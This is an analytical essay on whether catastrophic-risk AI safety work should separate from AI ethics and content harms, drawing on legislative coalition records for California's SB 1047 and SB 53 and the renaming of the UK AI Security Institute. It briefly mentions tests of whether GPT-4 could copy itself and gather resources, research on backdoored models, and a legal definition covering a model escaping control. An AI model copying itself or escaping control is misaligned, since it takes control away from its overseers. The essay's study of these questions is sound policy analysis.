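# The costs of separating catastrophic-risk AI safety from AI ethics and content harms

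## What would be separated, and why some people want to

People often use "AI safety" to mean preventing quite different harms from artificial intelligence. Some mean catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable damage, either through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. ("Existential risk" refers to the most extreme cases, human extinction or something equally final.) Others mean the concerns of AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy that deals with fairness, discrimination, accountability, labour and surveillance. Many users of chatbots and image generators know the term mostly from content harms, which come from what a model writes or depicts, such as slurs, stereotypes, falsehoods and sexual images of real people. Some people who work on catastrophic risk want to separate it from the rest in name, remit, organisation, alliances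 or public speech. Work on bias and offensive content draws partisan attacks, and they fear these will spread to work on weapons and loss of control.

An example of catastrophic-risk safety is the extra safeguards that several AI companies put on new models in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists this among the year's notable developments. A standard case in AI ethics is a health algorithm, already in use, that under-referred Black patients. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites it alongside face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and gender. A content harm that became notorious in early 2024 was Google's Gemini model producing pictures of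 America's founding fathers as Black. Critics on the American right called this "woke AI", their label for models that they believe carry progressive bias.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats the difference between the two research fields as mostly one of emphasis, with grey areas in between. He recalls that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had thought only months earlier that the two terms were near-synonyms. Häggström also advises against still calling safety problems long-term and ethics problems near-term, since many leading experts now think AI could rival humanity for control within the decade. Timing is a poor way to sort the harms in any case, because discrimination by AI systems and cyberattacks carried out with AI tools are both present harms.

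### How one phrase came to cover all three

Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began deploying AI systems. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety work began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and grew out of Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. Ethics researchers gathered at new conferences on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI.

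The phrase "AI safety" was deliberately broad early on. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted it around 2015 to make their concern look legitimate by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger belongs to that community and was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute (the UK institute). His example of the broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, such as an office cleaning robot disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess. Its introduction describes privacy and fairness as worthwhile work but leaves them to others. The separation is incomplete, though, because the paper lists both near the end under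 "Related Problems in Safety", and one of its own examples of failure in unfamiliar conditions is a language model that produces offensive text with high confidence.

When chatbots arrived, a single product posed all three kinds of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published when the model was released in March 2023, puts harmful content and "harms of representation" in the same list of safety challenges as the proliferation of weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". The company had recruited more than 50 experts, in fields including fairness and nuclear risk, to look for faults in the same model. An outside group tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

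Governments also grouped catastrophic risks with other AI harms. Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the British government's discussion paper for its November 2023 AI Safety Summit covered societal harms, including bias, alongside misuse and loss of control. The new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills.

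Fearnley and Habli compare current uses of "safety" with its meaning in safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has stretched to cover phenomena that engineers treated as peripheral, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and they call this process "concept creep", after a term from psychology. Counting existential risk as new is debatable, since extinction is clearly damage to human health. They do so partly because it rests on speculation about future systems and partly because it covers lost human autonomy as well as death. If they are right, neither camp uses the word in its original sense.

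### The dispute of March 2024

By early 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of executives, academics and others who advise the White House, had held a panel on what the term "AI safety" should cover. A journalist at the news site Semafor collected opinions from people outside the panel, and the resulting article, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), is still the clearest record of the disagreement.

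Yudkowsky wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks to make fair loans with AI, because different problems need different thinking. He said most people in the field of AI bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for the effort to prevent extinction in order to kill that effort. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long focused on existential risk, asked for precision and said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, called the confusion of terms purposeful and said it served "people obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion.

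Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the opposite history. In *Science* in 2023, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. In Nelson's account, academic researchers first marked out the field, technology companies' "trust and safety" teams built on their work, and safety was broad throughout. The UK institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future advanced systems. Nelson said American policy had kept the broad sense, which included teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

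Neither history is entirely accurate. Yudkowsky's suspicion conflicts with Krueger's recollection that the people worried about extinction had themselves broadened the phrase years earlier, for their own purposes. Nelson describes Britain's focus as narrow, but the UK institute's early description of its work, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Several groups had some claim to the word "safety", so knowing who used it first settles very little. The practical question is whether sharing the word, and the budgets and institutions that go with it, does more harm than good to work on catastrophic risk.

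### The case for separation

The two fields need different expertise. Testing whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen takes people who know pathogens, while finding out whether a bank's model lends fairly takes statisticians and people who know lending law. The research literature already reflects this. In the papers compared for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), only safety researchers wrote about catastrophic risks or backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), and most of the methods for examining a network's inner workings appeared only in their work. Ethics researchers wrote far more about bias, labour conditions and the environment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers cluster heavily within their own field and that links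 between the fields are fragile. They want the fields to integrate, but someone who favours separation can see the clustering as a sensible division of labour.

Albergotti applies the point to institutions, arguing that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff, check that every product is safe and cut carbon emissions. The argument is persuasive about staffing and overloaded mandates, but less so about names and alliances, because a single body can hire several kinds of specialist, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

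Another argument for separation is that it would make safety easier to measure. If "safety" covers every good property a model might have, a company can improve one of them and advertise progress on all. Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether widening "safety" is good overall, but they list blurred categories among the drawbacks. The blurring makes it harder to know which tests measure safety, and easier to pass off a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They also think that some boundary between fields helps settle who is responsible for what.

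People worried about extinction have less need of a broad label now that their field has grown. When they were few, being grouped with topics such as self-driving cars gave their work credibility. Silva counts 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and finds that safety research grew from 0.5% of them in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Silva deplores the trend and notes that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. That number is low partly because the method put each paper in exactly one class and included discrimination in the definition of ethics.

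But the idea's urgency comes from politics. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that AI companies must test their models for help with biological weapons. An opponent who argues on the merits has to explain why such tests are a bad idea, which is hard. If the body that would run the tests also has views on the ethnic mix of generated pictures, the opponent can talk about the pictures instead. One person who attended the 2024 panel warned Albergotti that if people lump content moderation, which is inherently political, together with bioweapons, which are not, "AI safety" may come to mean "woke AI".

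Krueger writes that this has since happened. He says the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated safety with "wokeness" and used the confusion to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks early work on language models made the conflation easier, because racial and gender bias were among its major targets. Some of the people affected rebranded their work as "AI security".

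So the fear has a basis, though Krueger himself is unsure how successful the tactic has been. He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which makes bias a complaint of both parties. Nelson also told Semafor that the wider set of issues had some bipartisan support. The case for separation treats catastrophic-risk safety as uncontested and ethics and content harms as contested, which oversimplifies both. A rule that binds the richest companies in the world will meet opposition even without a dispute over a picture of George Washington.

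### The "second cause" essay and the climate comparison

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a web forum long used by people concerned about existential risk, makes the fullest recent argument that advocating for one cause can weaken another. In the essay's example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute to deflect it, and in between posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but if she has attention to spare for it, people will wonder how real the asteroid is and start to see it as a political issue.

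The author accepts that the movement has to engage in politics, because it asks governments to control computing power, impose liability and sign treaties. The author distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the goal itself requires, from "hobby politics", which is everything else, and argues that hobby politics reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who don't already agree.

The author treats climate change as a warning, because the issue polarised even though its advocates had as universal a message as any. The author gives several reasons. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions portraying climate as a left-wing pet cause. The proposed remedies resembled policies the left already liked. Activists also took positions on one passing cause after another, so sceptical Republicans who might have been persuaded saw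 climate action as part of a package they disliked. The author concludes that bipartisan support is unstable and takes constant effort. The author proposes that safety organisations stay formally non-partisan and offer no opinions on other subjects, that people keep their other causes more private the more public their role is, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

However, discipline would have removed only the last of those reasons. Oil companies would have fought a carbon tax even if climate activists had never mentioned any other issue, and AI companies have financial interests to protect too. The author partly concedes this, saying that hostile actors will push in any case and that the aim is to avoid giving them needless ammunition. That aim is reasonable, but the benefit is smaller than the comparison first suggests.

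Commenters on the essay raised other difficulties:

- One held that aversion to the left had already done harm. Safety-minded people who might have opposed AI companies from outside went to work for them, and the companies ended up in a race. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, and that Republicans hold power until at least 2028.
- Another offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about dozens of subjects without leaving anyone in doubt that he takes climate change seriously. The author answered that every stray opinion repels somebody, and that Stallman had damaged his own causes again and again.
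- A third called the climate story oversimplified. Prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split almost evenly on climate action, so the issue doesn't divide cleanly into left and right.
- The same commenter remarked that many people in the movement see these causes as a single problem, or trace them to a shared root.

The last objection matters most for separation because it concerns what counts as a second cause. The essay's examples of hobby politics are the Middle East, immigration, feminism and housing, so applying its argument to AI ethics takes a further step. Zoning is unrelated to asteroids, but a biased hiring system and a model that helps with weapons may come from the same company, and one liability law could cover both. A closer parallel would be an astronomer who also speaks up about small meteorites breaking windows in her town. Some listeners might think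 she isn't serious about the large asteroid, while others might trust her more.

In a reply to commenters, the author comes closer to the subject, contrasting a technology that might end the world with "nasty deepfakes" and other mundane harms. The author calls the difference fundamental but adds that it doesn't make the deepfakes any less nasty. A difference in stakes is a reason to put one problem first, but it doesn't show that work on the other reduces support for the first. To show that, someone would need evidence that the people whose support is needed see AI ethics as part of a partisan package, and that they would notice its removal and believe it was real.

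### Five forms of separation

People who argue about separation often mean different things by it. Yudkowsky asked Semafor's readers for different names, a much milder request than asking anyone to break with an ally. The forms of separation below are listed from mildest to strongest, and an organisation can adopt one without the others. Their costs differ in kind as well as size.

1. **A new name.** The work, the staff and the allies stay as they were. This costs little beyond some confusion, though a name is hard to keep. Ben Landau-Taylor, in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile but attentive account, describes how the people worried about extinction gave up "AI safety" for "AI alignment" once others had taken it up, and then lost that name in the same way. Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody was likely to steal, never caught on. The British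 government took a new name for the UK institute in February 2025, when "Safety" became "Security".

2. **A narrower remit.** An organisation stops covering some harms, whatever it calls itself. The first full edition of the international survey, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, had chapters on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped those subjects and kept the title. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs it, explained that rigorous analysis is most valuable for the uncertain risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that a United Nations panel would complement the work. The new edition still covers scams and sexual images made without consent, and Nelson appears among the senior advisers to both. The cost here is lost coverage, which depends on whether anyone else picks up what the organisation put down.

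3. **Separate staff and money.** Different teams, budgets or institutions handle the different harms. Google went the opposite way around the start of 2024, when it moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. Division protects specialists from an overloaded mandate, and it may also mean paying twice for methods that both groups use.

4. **Separate alliances.** Catastrophic-risk groups stop campaigning alongside civil rights organisations, unions or child-safety groups. Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, gives a reason to consider it: the very broad alliance that formed against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws is good at blocking things, but has little agreement on substance and is hard to turn towards anything else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the contrary complaint, that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before they had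 built a coalition with broad appeal. The price of this form is votes, money and volunteers, and it varies with who would leave.

5. **Public disavowal.** People who work on catastrophic risk tell the public that work on bias or content is trivial, illegitimate or a political project. Solana's remarks to Semafor have the tone, though he spoke as a critic of content moderation. Disavowal may please opponents of "woke AI" in a way that a quiet change of remit cannot. It also insults people whose help a campaign may want later, and of the five it is the hardest to take back.

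## Which allies would be lost, and which gained

What a campaign loses by breaking with its allies depends on who they are and what they contributed. Public records are a better guide to part of this than memory, because people tend to remember the famous supporters and the quarrelsome ones. When a bill reaches a committee in California's legislature, the committee's staff publish an analysis that ends with a list of the organisations registered for and against it, so anyone can check who supported the bill.

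Two Californian bills by State Senator Scott Wiener make a good test, because both set duties for catastrophic risk and did not cover bias or offensive content. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a means of shutdown and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

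SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires the largest companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. If outside groups back only work that covers their own concerns, few of them should have supported either bill.

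### Who registered

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters of SB 1047 in June 2024. In September 2025 it listed 56 supporters of SB 53, or 54 counting the three entries for Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, as one. The table sorts the supporters by main line of work.

| Main line of work | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
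| Catastrophic risk and AI safety research | 14 | 15 |
| Child safety, youth and family | 1 | 14 |
| Labour | 1 | 3 |
| Consumer protection, privacy and oversight of technology companies | 0 | 6 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 2 |
| Civil rights and ethnic communities | 1 | 0 |
| Economic justice and progressive campaigning | 2 | 2 |
| Companies and investors | 19 | 8 |
| Universities and others | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **39** | **54** |

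Sorting the groups takes some judgement. Encode is listed as a youth group, although it also campaigns on catastrophic risk. The two organisations listed under AI ethics, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and TechEquity Action, could as easily go under consumer protection. But reclassifying a few groups doesn't change the main difference between the bills. In June 2024 SB 1047 had the backing of AI safety groups and start-ups, while SB 53 reached its last committee with support from almost as many child-safety and youth groups as catastrophic-risk groups.

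Part of that difference comes from timing, because the June list came three months before Newsom's decision and SB 1047 gained supporters all summer. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' own tally. By the end, their supporters included the National Organization for Women (NOW), ParentsTogether and five labour bodies: the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. So SB 53 had, if anything, less labour support than the vetoed SB 1047, though the Federation represents many unions and its signature may have made others unnecessary.

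The lists for SB 53 also changed quickly. The Senate staff's list, checked on 9 September, had 48 names, of which 42 match the list that the Assembly committee used two days later. Twelve organisations appear only on the committee's list, and nine of those are child-safety or youth groups. Most of that bloc seems to have joined in the bill's final days, too late to shape what it required.

A list of registered positions gives a start-up with a handful of staff the same weight as a union, and an organisation can register and then do nothing. The lists of opponents are still informative. In June 2024, nineteen organisations opposed SB 1047 outright and two more opposed it unless amended. For SB 53, the committee counted five outright opponents and four that opposed it unless amended. All of them were business groups, so no civil-rights, labour or AI ethics organisation registered against either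 bill.

The record for New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar risks, is patchier. More than 150 parents in the state signed a letter asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which organised the letter with ParentsTogether. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter against the bill, objected that it would create obstacles to innovation and unworkable burdens for developers.

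### Why they came

For anyone considering separation, the supporters' reasons matter more than their number. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) describes letters that three organisations sent to Newsom about SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA cited the bill's safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but attributed its interest to its members' experience of pornographic deepfakes and stolen likenesses. NOW argued that the disasters AI experts warn of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies to account. Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, compared AI with social media, whose harm to children had proved hard to reverse.

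SB 1047 would not have addressed most of SAG-AFTRA's and NOW's concerns about AI. For example, putting an actor's face in a pornographic video would not have counted as a catastrophe under the bill. But SAG-AFTRA had another bill on Newsom's desk that regulated digital replicas, and NOW had backed separate efforts to ban deepfakes made without consent. Both groups could support a narrow bill on catastrophic risk because other bills addressed their own concerns.

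Child-safety groups reasoned in much the same way about SB 53. Of the 23 organisations that signed a letter to Newsom on 24 September 2025, published by Encode (2025), 17 work mainly on children, young people or families. Only one, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, is close to the catastrophic-risk field. The signatories said that legislators had failed to act when social media was new, and that many of the same companies were now leading in AI. They mentioned Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who exposed harms at Facebook and Instagram without the protections that SB 53 would give whistleblowers at AI companies. They added that millions of young people already use products built on the most advanced models.

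That last point is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to make chatbots safer for children, and a child's suicide after months of talking to one would fall far below the law's threshold of 50 deaths. The groups' case rests mostly on precedent. They wanted to establish that technology companies must disclose what they know about danger, and were willing to start with dangers other than the ones they work on.

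Some of the parents in New York who signed the letter of 12 December 2025, published by the Tech Oversight Project, had lost children to what they describe as the harms of chatbots and social media. They urged Governor Hochul to sign a law mainly about what the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) calls "severe risks".

Much of the outside support for catastrophic-risk laws came from people who had suffered present harms or who represented those who had. They could accept a bill that left out their own problem, but they would be much less likely to accept being told that the problem was trivial, since it was their reason for getting involved.

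### The groups that stayed away

Civil-rights organisations are nearly absent. The Latino Community Foundation supported SB 1047, but the committee's analysis of SB 53 lists neither the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nor the NAACP, the country's best-known civil-rights groups, as a supporter or opponent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Oakland Privacy later supported SB 53 without conditions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took no registered position on it.

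The record doesn't show why civil-rights groups were absent. They may have thought the bills irrelevant, not wanted to be associated with the other supporters, or had too few staff to follow every AI bill in Sacramento that year. It would be wrong to count them as opponents, and also wrong to say that a narrower remit drove them away, because no one has shown that they were ever allies.

Chen (2023) did explain in general terms why people on that side might stay out. He wrote *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* two weeks after Britain's AI Safety Summit, as policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. He granted that it was shrewd of politicians to put both camps under one heading. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had done this by pairing protections in housing, work and education with technical rules for frontier models.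 Many advocacy groups had applauded it.

Chen worried that the broad "safety" label would limit what his side could ask for. People who object to constant surveillance and workers' declining power want to change how AI companies make money. Under that label, he argued, they would get audits, standards and reporting duties, which leave the business as it is. He drew a parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prisons grew. Chen concluded that people who care about AI's real-world harms should resist the broad label.

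The parallel is loose, because a duty to publish a safety plan gives a company no new power over anyone. But Chen predicted fairly well what kind of law "AI safety" would produce, since SB 53 consists largely of frameworks, summaries and reports. If his view is common in AI ethics, part of that field also wants separation, for reasons of its own, and catastrophic-risk groups would lose little by agreeing to it. Only two of SB 53's 54 supporters were AI ethics organisations, which also suggests the loss would be small. That count doesn't measure what the field might contribute outside legislatures, such as in research.

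### What the allies contributed

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and gathering support. SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025 each had three sponsors, two of which did not work mainly on catastrophic risk. These two allies were the same for both bills: Encode and the Economic Security Project's political arm, which campaigns on economic justice. The third sponsor, which did work mainly on catastrophic risk, was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project for SB 53.

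The economic campaigners stood to gain from CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned in both bills that would give academics and start-ups computing power they can't afford. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) lists wider access to computing power first among the bill's benefits. An August letter of support to the Assembly's appropriations committee, also published by Encode, describes the cluster before any duty on AI developers. SB 53 gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan CalCompute, and reserves three more for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The bill covered a narrow set of harms but included benefits its allies wanted, which may be part of why they stayed.

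Unions and women's groups also had large memberships. The Verge put SEIU's at nearly 2 million, NOW's at around 500,000 and SAG-AFTRA's at 160,000. These are national figures, and most members probably never heard of SB 1047, but a Democratic governor has reason to care what such organisations think. Nunes reminded Newsom in her letter that women had repeatedly voted for him because of his record on their rights. According to the sponsors, more than 4,000 supporters phoned his office in September 2024. AI safety research groups have few members to mobilise.

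SB 53's backers included smaller organisations with specialist skills, such as The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school. Bereaved parents have a standing that no expert has. A lobbyist can tell a governor that extinction is speculative, but would find it harder to say that to a parent whose child died after using a chatbot, even when the bill concerns a different danger.

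Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though the unions, the actors and the women's organisations supported it. He signed SB 53 after Wiener had made substantial concessions. According to the committee, Wiener's late concessions included dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic, which the law would directly regulate, supported SB 53 and praised its disclosure rules as an improvement on the previous year's technical mandates. Newsom's own expert group had also recommended much of the bill's content. With so many changes at once, no one can tell how much the child-safety groups contributed.

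New York followed a similar course. The parents had asked for the RAISE Act in the form the legislature had passed. Hochul signed it a week later, on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing on amendments with its sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

### Conservatives and the left

These gains have to be weighed against the conservatives whom a broad alliance might put off. A Republican legislator who looked through SB 53's supporters would find SEIU, Indivisible (a network formed in 2016 to resist Donald Trump) and, on the Senate's version of the list, the California Democratic Party. If the "second cause" argument is right, such a legislator will group the bill with everything else those organisations want.

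The votes provide only a rough check. When the Assembly's privacy committee took up SB 1047 in June 2024, its Republicans Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover did not vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). The bill got 48 votes on the Assembly floor that August, including those of Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Wiener later told the privacy committee, in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, that SB 1047 had passed both houses with bipartisan support. It had, though the Republican share was small, at least in the Assembly. Better-known supporters and opponents also did not divide neatly by party. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna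 opposed it, as did Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump.

SB 53 lost support in the state Senate between May and September 2025. The Senate first passed it 37 to 0, with all ten Republicans in favour, but approved the Assembly's version by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows. The eight were probably Republicans. Changes to the bill probably explain the lost votes better than its supporters do, although unions backed it and child-safety groups had just joined them. In May the senators had been voting mostly on whistleblowers and a computing cluster. The Assembly then added a duty on AI companies to publish safety frameworks, which gave senators who dislike regulating business a new reason to vote no, whoever supported the bill.

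The opponents' arguments also fit that explanation. In the passages that the two Californian committees' staff quote, business groups raise concerns about vague definitions, trade secrets, penalties and the risk of driving companies away. None mentions diversity programmes or the politics of chatbots, so removing AI ethics groups from the coalition would not have answered any of these objections.

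Some of the people who worry about content are also potential allies on the right. The Parents Television and Media Council, which the conservative activist L. Brent Bozell founded to campaign against sex and violence on television, supported SB 53, as did the Christian charity All Girls Allowed. Protecting children from what they see on screens is an old conservative cause, and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pressed technology companies about it. If a catastrophic-risk group tried to please the right by cutting itself off from every campaign about content, it would lose some of the people on the right who were already willing to help.

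However, California and New York are poor places to measure how much offending conservatives hurts a bill's chances. Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governors' offices, so neither bill needed Republican votes. Until January 2029, a federal law would need a Republican president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. An alliance that seems harmless in Sacramento might lose Republican support that a bill needs in Washington, and these lists can't show how much.

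Many people on the left regard AI as a product that doesn't work, sold by companies that need investors to believe otherwise. They have little reason to fear losing control of it, and may see warnings of catastrophe as advertising. Chen reported a version of this suspicion in 2023, when critics were accusing the "doomers" of distracting the public from the doomers' own stake in the technology. People worried about extinction have reason to question how firm an alliance with these skeptics would be, since the two groups disagree about whether the danger exists.

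Those who favour the alliance reply that the left is broad, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has warned publicly about existential risk. They also say the allies don't need to agree about the danger, because present and catastrophic harms both arise from a few companies being able to build and release what they like without answering to anyone. They argue that a rule restraining those companies helps against both, however capable the models turn out to be. Nunes backed SB 1047 for a similar reason.

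This reply is convincing for only some measures. Whistleblower protection, disclosure and legal liability are useful both to people who think AI is a fraud and to people who think it could kill everyone. Tests of whether models can help someone make biological weapons are useful only if the models are capable, and someone who thinks they aren't may see the tests as free publicity. Because the possible allies depend on the measure, a campaign should choose what it wants before ruling anyone out.

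### Whether allies leave when the cause narrows

Ten of SB 1047's 39 early supporters appear again on the committee's list for SB 53. The numbers are very small, but outside allies returned at the highest rate, contrary to the usual warning that separation will make allies leave a cause that no longer includes theirs. Of the six supporters that were neither catastrophic-risk groups nor companies, four came back: SEIU, Indivisible, Encode and the Economic Security campaigners. The Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University did not. Only three of the 14 catastrophic-risk groups and three of the 19 companies returned.

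That is evidence against the strong form of the warning, that a narrow remit leaves catastrophic-risk groups without allies. It doesn't settle the weaker form, that narrowing the remit drives some allies away. SB 53 put a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047, but both bills covered only catastrophic risk. Testing the weaker form would require a campaign that began with both discrimination and catastrophic risk and later dropped discrimination, with the same opponents and the same governor. NOW and SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 and are missing from the lists of SB 53's supporters, but the milder bill faced weaker opposition, so its sponsors may not have needed their help.

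Groups can also support a bill more easily than they can join a movement. NOW could sign a letter about SB 1047 without attending other groups' conferences or agreeing with them on what "AI safety" means. An alliance against federal override of state AI laws requires even less of its members, because each may have a state law of its own to protect. This is one reason for the pattern Leicht describes, in which an alliance is very good at blocking but agrees on little else. A catastrophic-risk group that refused to work with the others there would give up help that required almost nothing in return.

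The loss of allies therefore differs a good deal between the forms of separation. As far as the records show, these campaigns lost no allies by having a narrower remit, and the unions and parents who joined had other bills for their own concerns. Refusing to campaign with such groups would have left each Californian bill with one sponsor instead of three. The effect of public disavowal is unknown, because no sponsor told the parents who wrote to Hochul that what happened to their children was less important.

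## How to tell a change of remit from political capitulation

Narrowing its remit can hurt a body even if it keeps every ally, because people may think it gave in to political pressure. From outside, dropping a subject to specialise looks much like dropping it out of fear, and the body will probably call it "focus" in both cases. The UK institute and the American government's AI testing body (the US centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute) both faced this suspicion in early 2025.

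### The British renaming

When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks of new AI models, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for early testing: capabilities that could help malicious users, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. The paper also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

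Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to research criminal misuse.

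Kyle gave a fuller defence ten days later. In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body. In both documents, he said the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start.

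"Always" is hard to reconcile with what the previous government had said. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, gave evidence to MPs the week after it. When the chair asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). However, a remit is only a plan, and Hogarth may have been describing what the staff actually did.

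Critics had different objections. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said the government had previously promised to tackle these harms through the agency, and that he could not tell whether any plan for them remained. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

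Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the work the renamed institute was keeping. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the renamed institute might examine the dangers of using advanced models in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get such systems approved before they were ready, and that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

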